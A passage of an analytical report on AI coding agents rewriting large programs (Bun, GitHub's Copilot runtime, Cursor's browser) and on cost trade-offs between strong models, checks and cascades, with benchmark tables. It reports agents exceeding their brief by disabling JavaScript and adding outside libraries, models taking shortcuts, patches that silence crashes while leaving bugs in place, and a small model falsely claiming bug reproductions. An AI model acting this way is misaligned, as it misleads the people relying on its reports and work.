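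If the 19 regressions were in 19 different files, about 1.3% of the files had one. At that rate, if faults are independent, the chance of a port with no regressions is about six in a billion. For a 50% chance, the rate would have to be 27 times lower. For a program this large, it is more useful to ask how many faults remain and how quickly somebody will find them than whether there are any.

Bun's team later completed 11 rounds of automated security review and ran its parsers on generated inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by finding Bun's new version number and the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy. Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that "barely anyone noticed" anything else. Such wide use is good evidence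 that the main features work, though a single product won't use everything Bun can do. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes.

In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, the developer Lockwood (2026) doubts that the port was finished when Sumner merged it. By 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a numbered release, after years of releasing at least monthly. Open change proposals from the project's bot, which Lockwood treats as a proxy for Claude's work, had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. This growth suggests that agents were producing changes faster than the team could deal with them, though the backlog is a poor measure of defects, since a proposal may fix an old bug or add a test. The gap in releases suggests that getting from passing tests to a release took far longer than 11 days.

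### GitHub's port in 128 pieces

Bun's agents translated everything at once, and for the first days none of the new code ran. GitHub replaced its TypeScript with Rust piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes, while continuing to release new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). An interface between the two languages let the new Rust parts work with the remaining TypeScript. When a fault appears just after one piece has changed, that piece is the likely cause. Sumner had considered this approach for Bun but rejected it because it requires a lot of temporary connecting code.

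Both approaches address an old problem with rewrites. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take two years or more, because the original keeps gaining features that the new version must copy. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, so the original had little time to change. GitHub's team kept extending the runtime during its rewrite. Toub still finished in a few months what would once have taken a whole team "a year or two", according to a passage quoted in Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026).

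In its publicity, GitHub credited one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović considers this only narrowly true, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software. Jovanović adds that no person read all 800,000 lines. The average set of changes had about 6,250 lines of Rust. At 500 lines an hour, reading everything would take 1,600 hours, or nearly three people working full time for the whole 14.5 weeks. Much of the confidence in the code therefore had to come from automated tests and from running each piece in a working product.

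In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime is three to six times faster when it runs as a separate program. Running it inside another program is faster still, but as of October, users had to opt in to that.

### A browser with no exact answer

Cursor's agents built a browser with no earlier version to compare it with. Planning agents divided up the work, worker agents carried it out, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether to continue. In Willison's interview with the builder, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin says that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, mostly on GPT-5.2, and that nobody could steer a run once it had started.

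Lin describes three kinds of feedback. The project included the published standards for web pages, which the agents often cited in their code. The agents compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. Rust's compiler rejected many mistakes before the program ran. Each kind of feedback can miss many mistakes, because an agent can misread a standard, a screenshot covers one page at one moment, and code that compiles can still draw a button in the wrong place.

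The agents also made decisions that nobody had ruled out. One switched off JavaScript, which most modern sites need, because the part that runs it wasn't ready. Others added existing libraries, including one that calculates page layouts, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch. Lin blames the instructions, which never specified how much the agents should write themselves.

Lin let agents submit code that didn't compile, because insisting on perfect submissions would have slowed thousands of agents down. These errors usually disappeared within a few changes, and their number stayed stable. The policy makes sense for compile errors because the next agent that builds the project sees them. It wouldn't work for a layout fault that no screenshot reveals, and the faults that damaged later work in BOBA were silent ones of that kind.

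The resulting browser displays Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub slowly but usably. When Willison tried it in January, Google's home page had a garbled tab title and unstyled buttons, with a huge plus sign beside one of them (notes also in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Fortune (2026) called the system buggy, incomplete, expensive and unready for business use. Lin agrees that it isn't ready and says the aim was to study how large numbers of agents work together, not to produce a usable browser. It is still a fair criticism that a million lines in a week measures output and gives very little indication of how much of the browser works.

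### Is it the original that matters?

Going by these four projects, agents do best when they rewrite something that already works. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language, drew a similar conclusion after reading the code for Carlini's compiler. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Lattner expects AI to take on rewrites and translation, and design and stewardship to become more important for people.

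Projects are better divided by whether someone can decide automatically, and in detail, what the right result is than by whether they are rewrites or new products. Carlini's compiler, for example, was new code written without internet access, but it still had an excellent oracle because other people had already built C compilers and test suites. It did well where GCC or a test suite could check the result, and less well in the efficiency of the code it generated and the quality of its own source code, where "correct" has no such definition.

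Two browser projects come closer to testing this. Developers of Ladybird, an open-source browser, used agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, producing about 25,000 lines in two weeks. They required byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions and found no regressions, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor's agents had produced an unfinished browser with JavaScript switched off. But the Ladybird job was a fortieth of the size, and a person directed it through hundreds of small prompts, so the exact comparison of outputs can't fully explain the better result.

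Cursor also had agents rewrite existing software. Agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own editor from one interface library to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. Another agent made video rendering in a forthcoming product 25 times faster by rewriting it in Rust, and Cursor merged that code. Cursor was willing to put a rewrite into a product but never intended to do so with the browser, although neither rewrite is a controlled comparison with the browser.

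When agents port an existing program, the original helps catch errors only where someone compares the two versions. Ladybird's developers compared every intermediate result, whereas Bun's tests checked behaviour that earlier developers had thought to test, and the 19 regressions were in behaviour those tests didn't cover. A team can keep adding comparisons long after the port is done, because running the original can in principle show what the new version should do in any situation. For a new product, a person has to decide what the program should do before anyone can test it.

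### What nobody tried

None of the four projects included a comparison with another way of doing the same work. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to port it by hand, but no such team tried, so nobody knows how many regressions a hand port would have had. Nobody repeated the port with the same tests and a cheaper model, or with the same model and no reviewing agents. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the port's success came from Fable 5, the tests or Sumner's supervision.

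A little evidence, including Carlini's experience with successive versions of Opus, suggests that the model mattered. Lin also found GPT-5.2 much better than other models at staying on a long task, and found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, but gives no measurements. Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor all sell coding agents, and their staff chose which experiments to write about.

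Any list of successes has the same selection bias. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X, Discord, Bun and GitHub as companies that have rewritten large programs or are doing so. A company that abandons an agent-written port after a month has little reason to announce it, so such a list doesn't show what share of these projects fail.

Microsoft has published a count that includes failures, though for much smaller jobs. Over ten months, GitHub's coding agent proposed 878 changes to the core of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, and the team merged 535 (61%). Some of the rest may still have been under review, and a team can reject a change for reasons other than a mistake.

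## When do checks and redundancy replace a stronger model?

None of the four large projects can settle this, so the comparison has to come from smaller tasks. It also needs a common unit. A stronger model usually costs more per attempt, while a cheaper one needs more spending on tests, reviews and repairs. One such unit is the expected cost of a job:

K = A + V + R + uL

Here A is the cost of the attempts, V is the cost of checking them, and R is the average cost of dealing with rejected work. The last term multiplies u, the chance that a wrong result gets through, by L, the harm it does. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) uses a similar measure, the expected cost per completed task, including any escalation to a stronger model.

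In an invented example, a strong model costs $5 a job and leaves an undetected error in 5% of jobs. A cheap model with checks costs $2 a job, including rejected work, and leaves an undetected error in 8%. If each undetected error costs L dollars, the average total cost per job is equal when 5 + 0.05L = 2 + 0.08L, which gives L = $100. If an undetected error costs $20, the cheap model with checks has the lower total, at $3.60 a job compared with $6. If it costs $1,000, the strong model has the lower total, at $55 compared with $82.

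Making the pipeline cheaper would barely change this. Even if it were free, it would cost more overall than the stronger model whenever an error cost more than $167. Cutting its undetected errors from 8% to 6% would raise the break-even point to $300.

The cost of rejected work is easy to leave out of the calculation. Suppose the pipeline gives up on 10% of jobs, and the $2 omits the $20 of a person's time that each of those jobs takes. The true cost would be $4, and the strong model would be the better choice whenever an error cost more than $33. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a cheap model can need so many repairs and reviews that each accepted result costs more than it would have with the stronger model.

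Comparing a checked cheap model with an unchecked strong one can miss the best option, because the strong model can have a check too. Suppose the cheap model is wrong 20% of the time and its check catches 60% of those errors, which gives the 8% rate of undetected errors. If the same check adds $0.50 to the strong model's price and catches the same share of its errors, the strong model's rate falls to 2%. The checked strong model is then a better choice than the cheap pipeline whenever an undetected error costs more than $58.

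### Model or feedback on BOBA

BOBA allows a comparison of several of these options on the same 280 chains. The table shows the share of chains that each model completed on its first attempt, with and without Cuadron and Gupta's "verification failed" message after each failure. The best-of-eight column gives the coverage of eight unaided attempts. Call counts are medians per chain.

| Model | Unaided | With messages | Best of eight | Calls, unaided | Calls, with messages |
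|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 83.9% | 217 | 234 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 82.9% | 401 | 486 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 72.1% | 293 | 350 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 63.9% | 182 | 209 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | 77.5% | 739 | 902 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | 60.7% | 190 | 222 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 76.1% | 560 | 684 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.7% | 46.8% | 60.0% | 299 | 355 |
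| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 68.2% | 389 | 497 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 367 | 496 |

With messages, Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash match unaided Opus 5.5, the strongest model. The other six do not, and four of them would still fall short with eight attempts and a perfect selector.

The three models that catch up with Opus 5.5 need two to four times as many calls. To be cheaper overall, GLM-5.3-Flash would have to cost less than about 24% as much per call as Opus 5.5, GLM-5.3 less than 32%, and Opus 5 less than 45%. Making eight attempts is much more expensive. For GLM-5.3, it would take about 4,500 calls, compared with 684 for one attempt with messages, and would add only 7 or 8 more points.

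GLM-5.3 with messages matched Opus 5.5 without them on completed chains, but at least one working test broke during 35% of GLM-5.3's chains, compared with 21% of Opus 5.5's. If people use the software after every request, the stronger model is still the better choice.

Counting calls also leaves out the cost of checking, because the benchmark provided a perfect check for free. If a person paid $60 an hour spent five minutes testing each request instead, checking a chain would cost $100, probably more than the bill for either model.

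Changing the harness helped less than either option. Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models on 58 chains under three other harnesses, and no model did better than it had under the original one. GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 32 completed chains to 15 under one of the others, so it may not match Opus 5.5 under a different harness.

### Ten agents and 63 crashes

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a later test on 63 crashes from the competition's final. The Georgia Tech team tested ten combinations of four harnesses and five models. Each combination had up to three attempts per crash and received the error output whenever a patch failed to compile, failed the project's tests or did not stop the crash.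 People then read all 630 patches.

The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the crashes and the weakest about 36. In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed 33. The model mattered more than the harness. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 produced the clearest improvement, while changing the harness typically shifted the result by a few patches. Each configuration ran only once, so differences that small could be chance.

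All ten configurations had the same automatic checks, so the study tests what a better model adds when the checks stay fixed. Among the patches that passed every check, about 20% were wrong for the best configurations and about 40% for the worst. Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did. Others left the underlying bug in place, for example by enlarging a buffer instead of correcting the miscalculation that overflowed it.

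Team Atlanta then gave GPT-5.3 Codex the passing patches from several configurations and asked it to pick one. Its choices consistently matched or beat the best configuration in the group, unlike many of the majority votes among program versions. Groups of three did best on average, and larger groups cost more without reliably doing better. Redundancy helped here, but the models it was added to were already strong.

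*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 213 harder repairs, chosen so that the fault lies outside the functions named in the crash report. It also checked patches more strictly, using extra crashing inputs and comparing the program's normal output with that of a correct fix. On average, 83% of patches stopped the original crash, but agents solved only 45% of the tasks.

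| Harness | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% |
| Buttercup (competition system) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (competition system) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.6% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 42.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.9% |

Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol within OpenHands added 16 points. The choice of harness could matter as much. Opus 4.8 scored 9 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 points lower in RoboDuck than in Codex. Team Atlanta's ranking of model above harness therefore seems to hold only among good general-purpose harnesses.

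When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit for three agents from $5 to $25 per task, the agents gained only 1 to 2 points. The average run had cost under $3. A better model that doubled this cost but cut the share of wrong patches from 40% to 20% would save money if each wrong patch cost more than about $15.

### Why a cascade depends on its check

A team can use models in a cascade, where a cheap model attempts each job first and a stronger one takes over if a check rejects the result. One competitor in the AI Cyber Challenge did this, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the competition's systems.

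Let the cheap model be right with probability p, and let its attempt and the check together cost a. If the check has catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, the share of jobs that go on to the strong model is

e = (1 − p)c + pf

If the strong model costs b per job, the cascade costs a + eb. The cascade is cheaper than using the strong model for every job only if the share of jobs it finishes without the strong model, 1 − e, is greater than a/b.

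The errors come from two places. Some wrong results slip past the check, and the strong model fails on some of the jobs it receives. If s is its success rate on those jobs, the share of wrong results is

(1 − p)(1 − c) + e(1 − s)

Suppose the cheap model is right on 60% of jobs and costs $1, including a check that never rejects correct work. The strong model costs $5 and solves all of those jobs plus 75% of the rest, so it is wrong on 10% of all jobs.

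| Catch rate | Sent to the strong model | Cost per job | Wrong results | Cascade wins if an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | $3.00 | 10% | any amount |
| 95% | 38% | $2.90 | 11.5% | under $140 |
| 80% | 32% | $2.60 | 16% | under $40 |
| 50% | 20% | $2.00 | 25% | under $20 |

A check that misses more errors makes the cascade look cheaper, because fewer jobs reach the expensive model. If the check caught 61% of errors, as Luo and colleagues' command-line agents did, the cascade would be wrong on about 22% of jobs.

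The catch rate can also fall when the cheap model improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found that, on mathematics problems, a fixed verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small model and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, whose mistakes were more convincing. On harder problems, a stronger verifier accepted about 5% of wrong answers, but it sent 46% of all questions to the expensive model, although only 39% of the answers were wrong.

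The team running a cascade may not notice the problem. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, which also retrained the cheap model on its rejected answers, the error rate calculated from the verifier's verdicts stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A team needs to check a sample of accepted work without relying on the verifier to know what share of errors the verifier catches.

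It is also easy to overestimate s, because the strong model receives the harder jobs. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports a mathematics cascade that answered 97.95% of questions correctly, compared with a forecast of 98.92% based on the strong model's accuracy over all questions. Using the strong model throughout would have cost 2.19 times as much as the cascade, or 2.70 times as much if the cost of checking were left out.

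### What coding cascades have saved

*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov et al., 2026) simulated a cascade from recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified. The small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, had up to two hours per bug. If it ran out of time or its patch failed the tests, the much larger GLM-4.7 started from scratch. The cascade used 16.4% less GPU time than GLM-4.7 alone (33.5% less on easy bugs) and fixed 73.4% of the bugs instead of 71.2%.

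The saving is modest because the small model's failed attempts also cost money. GLM-4.7-Flash fixes about 43% of the bugs, so if it were free, using the large model only for the rest would save about 40%. The average bug also took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6. Perfectly predicting which bugs were hard would have saved only 1.5 percentage points more.

The simulation checked attempts with the benchmark's own tests, which a team fixing a new bug doesn't have. The cascade's success rate was higher because these tests let it pick the better of two attempts. GLM-4.7 would probably also have passed 71.2% with a second attempt and the same tests.

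*CodeRescue* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) adds cheaper responses to a failure. After a failed attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a trained router uses the error message to choose whether nano should repair its code, start afresh or hand the problem to GPT-5.4. At one setting, this solved more problems than always handing over, at 35% of that approach's average recovery cost. The figure covers only recovery after the benchmark has detected a failure, so it again leaves out the consequences of missing one.

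Other systems can hand a job to the stronger model before the cheap model has finished. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets the cheap model work for three turns, then uses a small trained model to predict from those turns whether the cheap model will succeed. This gave a better trade-off between cost and bugs fixed than predicting from the bug report alone, even after including the cost of the early turns on jobs that moved to the stronger model. The stronger model starts again from the original report, because reading a weaker model's reasoning can lead it into the same mistakes.

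*Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest accounting of costs. In its system, a small model first explores the project and writes a page of notes naming the relevant files and, if possible, a test that reproduces the bug. The system runs each claimed reproduction in a sandbox and removes the false ones. A router then chooses which of four larger models will make the fix. The costs reported for 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro include the small model's computing and the sandbox.

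| System | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 158 | $0.757 | $1.274 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 149 | $0.106 | $0.190 |
| Full system with router | 159 | $0.137 | $0.230 |
| Kimi K2.5 with the notes, no router | 159 | $0.136 | $0.227 |

The system matches Opus 4.6 at less than a fifth of the cost, but most of the saving comes from using Kimi K2.5, which is cheap and almost as good. The router did nothing useful, since it sent 263 of the 266 tasks to Kimi. Adding the notes to Kimi cost about $8 over the whole benchmark and came with ten more solved tasks, or $0.80 each. Moving from Kimi to Opus cost $173 for nine more, or $19 each. But a difference of ten tasks could be chance. In a separate trial on 99 tasks, three of the four models did better with the notes and the strongest did worse, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

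The sandbox was clearly necessary. The small model claimed to have reproduced the bug in 249 tasks, and 174 of those claims were false. Running a test exposes these false claims immediately, and checks that take little effort work best on errors of this kind.

Selective checking during a run has smaller benefits. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a small model that ranks alternative next actions at points where the choice seems to matter. Using this model raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost, so the average cost per fixed bug rose by about 10%. Each additional fix cost about as much as eight ordinary runs, so the checks are worthwhile only if a fix is worth at least that much. Checking every action cost much more without consistent gains.

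All of these systems should have to beat simple alternatives. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) compares cascades with the best single model available for the same budget. NS and colleagues' system solved 3.6 percentage points more of the tasks than a random split between Kimi and Opus would at the same cost.

### Substitutes or complements?

Checks and redundancy substitute best for a stronger model when the cheap model sometimes gets the job right and there is a way to identify its correct attempts. Both conditions held for GPT-5.4 nano, which reached a published score of Claude Opus 4.5 using eight attempts and a selector. They probably also hold for many routine bugs with good tests.

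Checks and redundancy can't supply a solution that the model never produces. GLM-4.7-Flash fixed one of the 45 hardest bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and GLM-4.7 fixed 16. A perfect check would reject GLM-4.7-Flash's other 44 fixes, but the team would still need another way to fix those bugs. Sometimes a stronger model isn't enough either. All eleven agents tested on PatchBench failed the same 67 of its 213 tasks.

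For jobs between these extremes, the value of a check depends on the job's length. Under the constant-hazard model, a check that halves the error rate at every step has the same effect as halving the length of the job, so it raises the chance of success from P to √P.

| Success without the check | Success with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| 10% | 32% | 22 points |
| 25% | 50% | 25 points |
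| 50% | 71% | 21 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |

The gain, √P − P, is greatest at P = 25%. A stronger model therefore makes the check more valuable when P is below 25%, so the two are complements, and less valuable when P is above 25%, so they are substitutes. The same model and check can be complements on a month-long project and substitutes on a task that takes an afternoon.

This calculation assumes that every model uses the check equally well, but models differ. In Luo and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 fixed more than twice the share of its wrong solutions that the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B did, so GPT-5.5 gains more from checking as long as it makes at least 43% as many errors as Qwen3.5-9B.

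On BOBA, too, the strongest model was the best at repairs. After a message, Opus 5.5 repaired 60% of newly failing tests, compared with 28% for Kimi K3 and 31% for GPT-5.6. But a stronger model doesn't always use feedback better. Without help, GLM-5.3 completed fewer chains than GPT-6 Astra, yet messages added 22 points to its score and only 3 to Astra's. A team considering a cheap model with checks should measure how well that model repairs its work, because its unaided score is a poor predictor of that.

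### What falling prices and new models change

Lower prices don't automatically favor cheap models. If both options in the first example cost a tenth as much and the harm from an error stayed the same, the break-even point would fall from $100 to $10. The strong model would then be the better choice for many more jobs, because using the cheap one would save only 30 cents.

But cheap models are improving too. Zhou and colleagues found that the best open models with fewer than 40 billion parameters fixed almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified in mid-2024 and 61.2% by early 2026. Price is also an unreliable guide to a model's strength. In the test by NS and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 solved ten more tasks than GPT-5.2 at about a fifth of the cost per task.

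A new model can also improve results faster than a team can build better checks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. On BOBA, a perfect check would have raised Opus 4.8 from 38% to 45% of chains, while switching to Opus 5.5 without any check raised it to 67%. The same check would have added 7 points to Opus 5.5 too, so it would still have been useful after the switch.

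Tests of what a program should do carry over to a new model much better than rules about how the agent should work, some of which lose their value after an upgrade. Atlantis, the system Team Atlanta built for the competition, includes parts designed for models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One limits every patch to a single function, and another rewrites the whole set of patches from a fixed template on each attempt. Shen and colleagues think these rules compensated for the older models' weak planning but now stop stronger models from exploring the code. Running on both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, with up to four times the budget, Atlantis solved 48.4% of PatchBench, compared with 59.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.
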